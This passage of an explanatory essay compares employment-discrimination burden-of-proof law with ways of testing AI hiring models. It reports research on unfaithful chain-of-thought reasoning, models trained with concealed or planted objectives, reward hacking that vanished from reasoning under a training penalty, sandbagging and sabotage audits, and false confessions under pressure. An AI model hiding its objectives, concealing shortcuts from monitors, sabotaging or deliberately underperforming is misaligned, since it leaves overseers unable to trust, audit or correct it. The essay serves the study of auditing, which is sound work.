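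Some appeals courts have moved towards a looser approach, in which judges consider all the evidence together. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, looks for a "convincing mosaic" of evidence. In *Ismael v. Roundtree* it revived the claim of a man who said his employer retaliated after he objected to discrimination over his Iraqi origin. The trial judge had concentrated on whether the employer's reason was false. According to Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, the judge had discounted evidence that included suspicious timing, inconsistent explanations and departures from normal procedure. Other courts are stricter. The Fifth Circuit requires proof both that the reason is false and that discrimination was the real motive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* (2025).

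The Supreme Court has changed the first step but left the framework in place. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that an Ohio agency had promoted a lesbian colleague over her and then demoted her in favour of a gay man. Some lower courts required majority-group plaintiffs like Ames to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was "the unusual employer who discriminates against the majority" (quoted in Best Lawyers). In effect, these courts assumed at the outset that such claims were less likely to be true, and so demanded more evidence. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement, because Title VII protects every individual equally. The ruling may be important for screening models, since most of the recent ones that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names.

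Thomas and Gorsuch used *Ames* to repeat their call to reconsider the framework, but the Court has not taken it up. It refused Licinio's petition on January 12, 2026, without asking New York to respond (Nelson Mullins, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*). It refused another challenge in May (Mealey's, *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More*, 2026) and declined again in October in the case of a Black career counsellor (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). These refusals set no precedent, so the Court could still take up the question.

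The defenders' case is partly practical. Courts use the same steps for age and disability claims, and overruling them would unsettle decades of decisions. Employers would also lose some predictability, as a management-side lawyer told Bloomberg Government. The steps let plaintiffs build a case without an admission of discrimination, and they make it risky for an employer to say nothing. A plaintiff who had to start with a mosaic of circumstantial evidence would need that evidence first, and the employer often has it. The worst results seem to come from judges who make plaintiffs prove their whole case on paper at the third step, which *Reeves* doesn't require. Leigh Anne St. Charles, a plaintiffs' lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, suggests that the justices could tell lower courts to apply the ordinary summary judgment rule. That would answer much of Thomas's criticism and still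 oblige employers to commit to a reason.

An employer's reason can be genuine but incomplete. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed a claim where race was one motivating factor among several. Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2 the McDonnell Douglas Doctrine* describes a recent petition over whether a plaintiff should have to disprove the employer's reason, given that an employer can act on both a true reason and a prohibited one.

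### Danfoss and the opaque pay system

European law does move the burden of persuasion. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for things like flexibility and training, and employees couldn't tell how these were calculated. A union showed that men in the grades concerned earned on average 6.85 percent more than women. In 1989 the European Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women across a relatively large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Otherwise the women couldn't have enforced their right to equal pay, because they couldn't identify which supplement caused the gap.

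If the evidence is evenly balanced, an American employer wins and an employer in Danfoss's position loses. The European rule also gives employers a reason to explain how they set pay. European legislators later applied a similar rule to other kinds of discrimination, shifting the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination.

The rule has limits in hiring, where a rejected applicant rarely has averages to cite. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same software job in Germany, and the company rejected her both times without an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to tell her anything as one fact suggesting discrimination.

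### The three steps when a model decides

Suppose the vendor's model has replaced the twenty recruiters and rejects the applicant. If she knows that the company used a model, she can make the same first showing as before. At the second step, the hiring manager can truthfully say that the model scored her at 61 and that the company interviews only people who score at least 70. This explains how the company rejected her but not why she scored 61. *Burdine* requires a reason specific enough for the plaintiff to contest, and a bare score arguably isn't one. American credit regulations require a lender to give a rejected borrower specific reasons, not just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score, but Title VII has no such rule.

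The vendor is better able to explain the score, but it may not be a party to the lawsuit. A model can also print a reason beside each score, but Karvonen and Marks found that this reason may omit race even when race decided the result.

The third step fits even less well, because nobody needs to have lied. The manager honestly relied on the score, and a court that asks only about honest belief might inquire no further. The nearest precedent is probably *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when an unbiased manager fires someone because of a hostile supervisor's reports. But that ruling depends on the supervisor's intent, and a court may decide that a model has no intent.

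The stated reason for a rejection is much easier to check when a model made the decision. Suppose the company says that the model marked the applicant down for never having used payroll software. An investigator can add that experience to her application and run it again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the model still rejects her, the missing experience doesn't explain the rejection. With a recruiter, the applicant would have had to find someone else who lacked the experience but got an interview.

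Even if the company's reason is true, the model may still have discriminated. Suppose it advances her once the payroll experience is added, but also advances her without the experience if her name suggests a different ethnicity. Her lack of experience and her name then both caused the rejection, since changing either would have got her an interview. Gorsuch himself wrote for the Court in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that an event can have several such causes. A judge who looked only for pretext would find that the company told the truth and might dismiss the case. Where investigators can rerun the decision, testing the effect of ethnicity directly therefore makes more sense than inferring it from a false excuse.

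The *Danfoss* rule fits models only in part. An applicant can't see how a model reaches its scores, but while Danfoss could have fixed the problem by publishing the criteria for its supplements, a company that rents a language model may have no criteria to publish. The company can instead use matched pairs to show that any gap is small. This makes it easier for the company to prove its innocence than it was for Danfoss, which could not have rerun its managers' decisions with the employee's sex changed.

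For the coaching subscription, the company could write the same three steps into its contract with the vendor. If subscribers ranked higher than their qualifications seemed to warrant, the vendor would have to explain why, and the company could then check the explanation with a matched-input test.

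## The reasons models give and what their internal activity shows

The company could also ask the model for its reasons. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a screening system could store this text with every ranking. A recruiter explains a decision after making it, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that he may not know what caused it. A model writes its reasoning first and uses it to produce the answer, so the text looks like better evidence than the recruiter's explanation.

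A model's stated reasoning is good evidence only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions the factors that changed the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the screening model marks an applicant down for a gap in her employment but would have overlooked the same gap in a coaching subscriber. Reasoning that cites only the gap is true, because the gap did count against her, but it omits that the gap counted because she was not a subscriber.

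### Testing reasoning with hints

An investigator can't tell from the text alone whether something is missing. Researchers therefore add a factor themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without help and then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Then:

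faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. It also depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 percent for the stolen answer key, 53.9 percent for the professor, and only 35.5 percent for a claim that the model itself had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

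These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues, whose test Young adapted, found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, probably because the new hints were blunter, the definition of acknowledgement was broader and the model may have changed. A second scoring method, which began with a keyword search, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 percent, compared with 53.9 percent under the main method. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, even if the model then appeared to reach his answer independently, while the main method counted only reasoning that relied on him.

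The test can also attribute a switch to the hint when the model would have switched anyway, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint on 21 of them, a rate of 70 percent. If it would have switched on 3 of the other 9 without the hint, the true rate is 21 out of 27, or 78 percent. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by leaving them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

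An investigator's findings also depend on which text they can read. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, though multiple-choice questions also give them little reason to explain their answers. A rejected applicant would usually see at most the final answer.

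### Reasons for rejecting an applicant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models read résumés for a software engineering job, reason in writing and decide whether to interview each candidate. A separate language model, rather than the researchers, chose which facts to vary. It read 30 of the applications, proposed facts that might sway a decision and produced versions with and without each one. A fact counted as an unmentioned bias if it pushed decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the models cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

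By this definition, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. One model favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description didn't mention languages. In a similar test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application said they belonged to a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

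All seven models date from 2025, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gaps in this year's models, so the sizes of these biases may be out of date. But Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning off wherever they could, so their results don't show whether newer models explain themselves more faithfully.

The method partly solves the problem of knowing which fact to change. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain facts, it detected 85 percent of these biases. But the method can test only the facts that the other model proposes, and a coaching subscription might not be among them.

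A response can also mention race without citing it as a reason for the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related clue in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok noted such facts and called them irrelevant, but a reader can't tell from the text whether they affected the decisions.

At these rates, an explanation that doesn't mention a factor is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. If an unbiased model never cites religion and a biased one omits it 87.6 percent of the time, the omission is only about 1.14 times as likely from the unbiased model. A company that was 90 percent confident the model was unbiased would become 91 percent confident. At the average rate in the hint tests, the omission would be 3.3 times as likely, and the company would end up nearly 97 percent confident. Reading more explanations may not help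 much, because a model that leaves out a factor once will tend to leave it out again. Reasoning that cites a forbidden factor as grounds for a decision is much stronger evidence, since an unbiased model would seldom write such a thing.

Written reasoning is probably more informative where a model can't do the task without it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research arguing that sufficiently complex tasks force a model to work through its steps in writing, where a monitor can read them. A model that had to deceive an employer over several weeks might well write out its steps in this way. The company is worried about a model adding a few points to a subscriber's score, which takes no planning, so written reasoning is weakest as evidence there.

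### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can also make reasoning less faithful by accident. They often train models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to the model's written reasoning.

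Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

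Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions reliably indicate how many shortcuts there were, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A chain of thought that didn't mention a shortcut therefore became weaker evidence that there wasn't one. If honest solutions never mention shortcuts, the likelihood ratio for this evidence fell from about 9 to 2.7.

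An employer who disciplined recruiters for writing "too old" in their notes would get cleaner notes but perhaps the same decisions. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The company should ask the vendor whether any stage of training graded the screening model's reasoning, because that affects how far the reasoning can be trusted, and the company can't tell from the text.

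Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Some reasoning may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps.

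### Training a model to report its objectives

Training can also make a model more forthcoming. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples built from 385 school-level questions. The model answered correctly in half of the examples and wrongly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the examples involved a hidden objective.

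The researchers then gave the model four longer jobs, each with a secret objective it was told to keep confidential. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. This is close to the kickback that worries the company. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider. The researchers also ran the same jobs without a secret objective, and afterwards asked the model whether it had one.

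Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely admitted to one in no more than 1 percent of the runs without one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When the researchers asked what the objective was, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the job, up from none before training. Giving it an innocent cover story to use under questioning reduced how much it revealed in only one of the four jobs.

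On these figures, the trained model is about 30 times as likely to deny having a secret instruction when it has none as when it has one. That makes its denial much stronger evidence than an omission from a chain of thought. Because the researchers knew which runs had no secret instruction, they could also measure how often the model falsely confessed, which someone questioning twenty recruiters can rarely do.

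The honesty carried over from two-line quizzes to jobs of up to 150 turns, but it depended on details of the training. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit errors they supplied, and not also to make them, it revealed nothing about its objectives in any job. The admissions also had to match what the model apparently believed, even where that was wrong. The trained model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before. It also became less obedient, following system instructions over conflicting user requests 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Because the model had been instructed to keep its objectives secret, some of its apparent honesty may be disobedience, although Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause.

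A more serious limitation is that every hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model transcripts of jobs done by the original GPT-4.1, it detected the secret objectives nearly as well, so the method may work largely because the model can reread the instructions and report what they contain. If the vendor's training had built in a preference for subscribers, the model would have no such text to reread. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might then favour subscribers without being able to put this into words. According to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's researchers said in July 2026 that Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, which sits on top of much more automatic processing. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right were apparently also unable to report what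 had influenced their choice.

### Three grades of internal evidence

Investigators can search a model's activations, the lists of numbers that Karvonen and Marks edited to remove race, for what the model doesn't report. Some findings about activations are stronger evidence than others, and only one kind comes close to proving what caused a decision.

The weakest finding is that the model *represents* a trait. An investigator trains a simple classifier to guess from the model's activations whether an applicant subscribes to the vendor's coaching. If it guesses well, the activations contain that information, just as the networks that Lohaus and colleagues trained to detect smiles contained information about gender. But the model may never use it, just as a recruiter may notice an applicant's ethnicity without discriminating.

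The evidence is stronger if the representation *predicts* the output, so that applicants rank higher when the activations signal a subscription more strongly. But this evidence has the same weakness as hiring statistics, because subscribers may write better applications and the model may be ranking them higher for the writing.

The strongest finding is that *removing* the representation changes the output. If the investigator deletes the subscription signal from the activations, leaves the application alone, and subscribers fall to the level of equally qualified non-subscribers, the signal was producing their advantage. The investigator still has to check that the edit didn't damage anything else. If the output doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use subscription status, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

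A court can establish that a recruiter noticed an applicant's ethnicity, and statistics may link ethnicity to his decisions, but no court can remove that awareness and have him decide again. Courts therefore have to infer the causes of human decisions from comparisons and discredited excuses.

### Finding and suppressing planted objectives

To remove a representation, an investigator first has to find it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for whatever sets a new model apart from models that researchers have already studied. They train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four open models. Each feature is a pattern that ideally corresponds to one recognisable idea, and a combination of a few features should roughly reproduce any activation. They then work out how well these features reproduce the new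 model's activations, and keep what is left over:

residual = new model's activation − reconstruction from the shared features

A second dictionary, trained only on these residuals, should pick up what is peculiar to the new model.

To test this, Wu and Che used extra training to plant three objectives, one at a time, in two small open models, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to defend Ptolemy's ancient astronomy, and to work in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity. They collected answers in which the objective appeared and matched answers in which it didn't, then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were in the first set. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. With two standard methods, tried only on Mistral, the best matching features ranked ninth and twelfth.

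The ranking shows that the feature predicts the output. To test for causation, Wu and Che suppressed the six highest-ranked features while the model wrote its answers. The share of answers expressing the planted objective fell from 100 percent to zero. Intervening only while the model read the question had no effect, so the objective seems to operate as the model writes.

This is much closer to proof of cause than anything a court can get from a recruiter, but the control is weaker than it sounds. Wu and Che report that the matched answers stayed at zero throughout, but those answers never expressed the objective, so an edit that made the model write bland nonsense would have produced the same result. Wu and Che acknowledge that such edits can make answers generic, and they use them to diagnose the model, not to repair it. The company would want to see that editing the screening model moved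 subscribers down and kept everyone else in the same order.

The ranking also required sorting answers by whether the objective appeared in them, so the researchers had to know what they were looking for. AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, tests whether internal tools help auditors who don't know what to look for. All three objectives were artificial and conspicuous. A small bonus for subscribers would change scores slightly, leaving nothing as obvious as a dessert to search for.

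In unmodified Qwen, Wu and Che found features connected with emergency powers, media suspensions and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced refusals from 100 to 64 percent and law-and-order framing from 100 to 42 percent on the political questions they had selected. It had almost no effect on 100 unrelated questions, such as recipes and mathematics, which is a better control than they had for the planted objectives. But unlike with the planted objectives, nobody knows the correct answer here, and the features stand out only in comparison with the four other models. A preference shared by all the reference models would be absorbed into the common dictionary and wouldn't appear in the residual. This is a drawback for hiring, because many of the models researchers have tested lean the same way on race and sex.

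### What single neurons could reveal

Researchers build these dictionaries because they have generally believed that each of a network's neurons, the small units that compute its activations, mixes several unrelated ideas. Internal audits would probably be cheaper and easier to check if investigators could read the neurons directly. Two experts who train separate dictionaries on the same model may get different features and argue about which are real, whereas the neurons are the same for both.

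But even a complete list of what every neuron does would mostly be evidence of what the model represents. Many neurons with harmless functions, such as detecting brand names or confident writing, could together favour the vendor's customers. To test for this, an investigator would still have to suppress those neurons and see whether the rankings changed.

Checking a model's stated reasons against its internal activity takes access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models rarely give. A rejected applicant can't run this check, and neither can the company using the model unless its contract provides for it. The vendor can, which is a further reason to give it the burden of producing this evidence.

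## Audits of models known to have a hidden objective

Suppose the vendor searches its model's internals and reports that it found no hidden objective. Either the model has none or the search missed it, and the report would read the same in both cases. To judge how much to trust the report, the company needs to know how often such a search misses a hidden objective that exists.

Ordinary models can't be used to measure how often audits find hidden objectives, because nobody knows for certain what objectives those models have. Researchers therefore train an objective into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the objective is, and count how often they find it. Airports do much the same when they send staff through security with dummy weapons. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, explains that objectives are planted for this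 reason, since an audit's own findings can't show what it missed. It would be hard to test investigators of recruiters this way, because someone would have to find recruiters whose secret prejudices were already known and let them judge real applicants.

### Four teams and one model

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known early test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Their language model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers had invented about fifty of these flaws, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The language model exploited them, including some that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had a single objective rather than fifty separate habits.

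Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its training data and weights, the numbers that define it, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's activations with dictionaries of features like those Wu and Che used. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

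Four teams are too few to establish a detection rate. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent, and the teams didn't all have the same access. They also couldn't repeat the audit, because they now knew the hidden objective. The Anthropic researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Success again depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internals.

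Access also mattered in a later copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that simple methods that used only the model's outputs failed to uncover its objective. One method had the model continue a passage about an AI assistant's strange behaviour. In the original model, 11.4 percent of the continuations revealed information about the flaws, but in the copy almost none did. A company that rents a screening model is usually in the same position as the fourth team.

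### AuditBench

Auditing one model with one objective can't show how well audits work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The behaviour most similar to a bonus for the vendor's subscribers is probably a model's slight tendency to promote itself when summarising information.

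The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and instructed to find the planted behaviour. It questioned the model under audit until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, and then made ten guesses. Another model, which had been given the answer, counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model, for a total of 896 with each set of tools.

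The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat. The researchers then added other tools one at a time. Text completion has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. User sampling has it write the user's next message. Prefilling lets the investigator choose the first words of the model's answer. These tools made almost no difference until a helper model took over writing the prompts and ran 20 or 100 varied ones at once.

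| Tools in addition to chat | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

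The "tool-to-agent gap", as Sheshadri and colleagues call it, is the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator achieves with it. The gap arose partly because the investigator left tools unused. It never used text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it had to operate that tool itself. Some tools also distracted it. For example, adjusting models' activations to make them more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

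Even good evidence didn't always suggest the right hypothesis. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it wrote code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. Its activations contained features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Checking a suspicion is much easier than forming the right one. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a fixed set of tests never exposed models' loyalty to a particular politician until the auditors knew which politician it was, and then at most 17 percent of the time. The company already suspects the vendor, so it at least knows whose interests to check.

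Tools that read or edit a model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that use only its outputs, though they helped with some models. One group of models was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a feature dictionary, and 15 with text completion and a helper model. This suggests that internal evidence is a poor place to start looking, but it doesn't make such evidence less useful for proving what caused a decision once an investigator has something definite to test. The best tools also need a kind of access that many vendors don't sell, so the figure for ordinary chat may be the realistic one for a customer.

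### How the model was made

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained half the models on invented documents that described the behaviour, and the other half on sample conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two kinds of further training to make the models less willing to confess. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded an average of 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 percent with the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations.

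The best tool's overall rate of 58 percent therefore covers a wide range of results. Text completion with a helper model found 86.6 percent of the behaviours in the easiest group, probably because a model trained on documents about itself tends to write similar documents when it continues a text. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the screening model had learned its preference from example rankings that favoured subscribers, it would probably be more like the models that were harder to audit.

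Some apparent misses may not be the investigator's fault, because the model may rarely show the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller models from the same collection. Only 7 showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model did. But the 58 percent comes from larger models, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests all of those showed their behaviour more often than the original model did.

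### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the screening model has a hidden preference, and an audit that catches 58 percent of such models finds nothing. Assume too that the audit never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would have a hidden preference. The audit would catch 29 of them and pass the other 21, along with all 950 harmless models. The chance that a model which passed has a hidden preference is then

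21 ÷ (21 + 950) ≈ 2.2 percent.

The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.42, so a clean result is about 2.4 times as probable if the hidden preference is absent as if it is present. With ordinary chat, which catches 35.5 percent of models with a hidden preference, a clean result lowers the chance of one only from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. At the average rate for the hardest group of models, the chance falls to 3.9 percent. An audit would have to catch about 81 percent of models with a hidden preference to bring the chance down to 1 percent, and about 98 percent to bring it down to 0.1 percent. A company that required only a preponderance of the evidence would not have needed the audit, since it was already 95 percent confident that the preference was absent.

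Even 2.2 percent overstates how well the audit would work on the vendor's model. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it had a reason to keep looking and never had to decide whether there was anything to find. It could also make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, because a judge who knew the answer picked out the right one. Someone auditing the vendor's model would have ten suspicions and no such judge. They would need further tests to check each one, and those tests might miss a subtle preference.

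The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a preference that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. However, their investigator was a small model with a modest budget. Today's best models would probably find more, but the experiment would have to be rerun to learn how much more.

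Repeating the audit would help only to the extent that its misses are random. If they were entirely random, a second clean result would lower the chance of a hidden preference to 0.9 percent. But misses depend partly on which behaviour the model has. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The company would therefore learn more from a second audit that used different methods.

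### False alarms

Every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior planted in it, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. To measure that, researchers have to include models with nothing planted in them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent held test conversations with all five, and a human researcher then had two hours to study the results. He rated each of the three saboteurs more than 97 percent likely to be a saboteur, and each harmless model less than 50 percent likely. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear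 sabotage by the other two, but the evidence was hard to spot among thousands of conversations.

This is a good result for an audit led by a person, but the saboteurs made no special effort to hide. The audit also included only two harmless models, and a method that wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time. Results were much worse in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. They classified one of five models correctly and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly.

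Prasanna, Tay and Westover's *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026) shows how an audit can produce false alarms by pressing a model too hard. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday requests, then questioned the copy instead of the original. They hoped the copy would acquire the hidden behaviour but not the tendency to conceal it.

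The method often worked on AuditBench models. Under the most insistent questioning, an average of 22 percent of the originals' answers were confessions, compared with 65 percent of the copies' answers. The figure for copies is somewhat generous because it comes from whichever stage of training produced the most confessions. But these copies started from the same base model as the originals, and when Prasanna and colleagues used a smaller model instead, the copies' rate was only 18 percent. For a group of originals that almost never confessed, the copies' rate was only 7 percent.

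The researchers also gave answers to an auditor, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, without telling it what the hidden behaviour was or whether there was one. From three answers given under insistent questioning, it identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78 percent of the time for the copies and 38 percent for the originals. The researchers then gave it answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. From 50 of these answers, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only 53 percent of the time under the mildest instructions, 49 percent when the instructions encouraged honesty, and 8 percent when the instructions forbade the Llama model to deny having a goal.

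The ordinary model had made up a goal, usually maximising user engagement, because its instructions left it little room to deny having one. A copy of another harmless model even confessed to a plan to replicate itself and accumulate data. Suspects under pressure sometimes confess to crimes they didn't commit, and a court would give little weight to a confession from someone who was not allowed to deny the charge. By contrast, the model that Li and colleagues trained to admit its errors could deny having a secret objective, and it hardly ever confessed falsely.

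These false-alarm rates make an accusation weak evidence. Suppose again that the chance of a hidden preference is 5 percent, and that the auditor always reports one when it exists. If the auditor also reports one in 92 percent of harmless models, its report raises the chance only to 5.4 percent. At the 47 percent rate found under the mildest instructions, the report raises it only to about 10 percent. Prasanna and colleagues note that the invented goals tend to be vague and could apply to most models, so a specific accusation that an investigator can check should count for more.

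False alarms also weaken a clean result, because harmless models then pass less often. Suppose an audit caught 58 percent of models with a hidden preference but wrongly flagged 47 percent of the others. If a model had a 5 percent chance of having a hidden preference before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance to only 4 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different experiments. But a vendor that reports a detection rate should also report the false-alarm rate from the same audit.

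### Objectives that arise in training

The company's model may have an objective that nobody planted. Audits of planted objectives may not be a good guide to such cases, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges about its own tests of auditing tools. For example, developers often train a model with a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. The model could easily learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

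This is hard to detect, because the two aims usually lead to the same behaviour. If the grader rewards correct code and users want correct code, a model serving either will write correct code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the aims by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

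gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the grader prefers its opposite.

A model that ignores both parties should have a gap near zero. A positive gap means it sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the users. This is a matched-input test that changes a belief instead of a name. No employer can run this test on a recruiter, because it would require two identical recruiters with opposite beliefs about what would earn them a bonus.

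Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained themselves, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership of OpenAI. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. The researchers attribute this error to that model's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but the method could also be wrong about a model whose loyalty is unknown.

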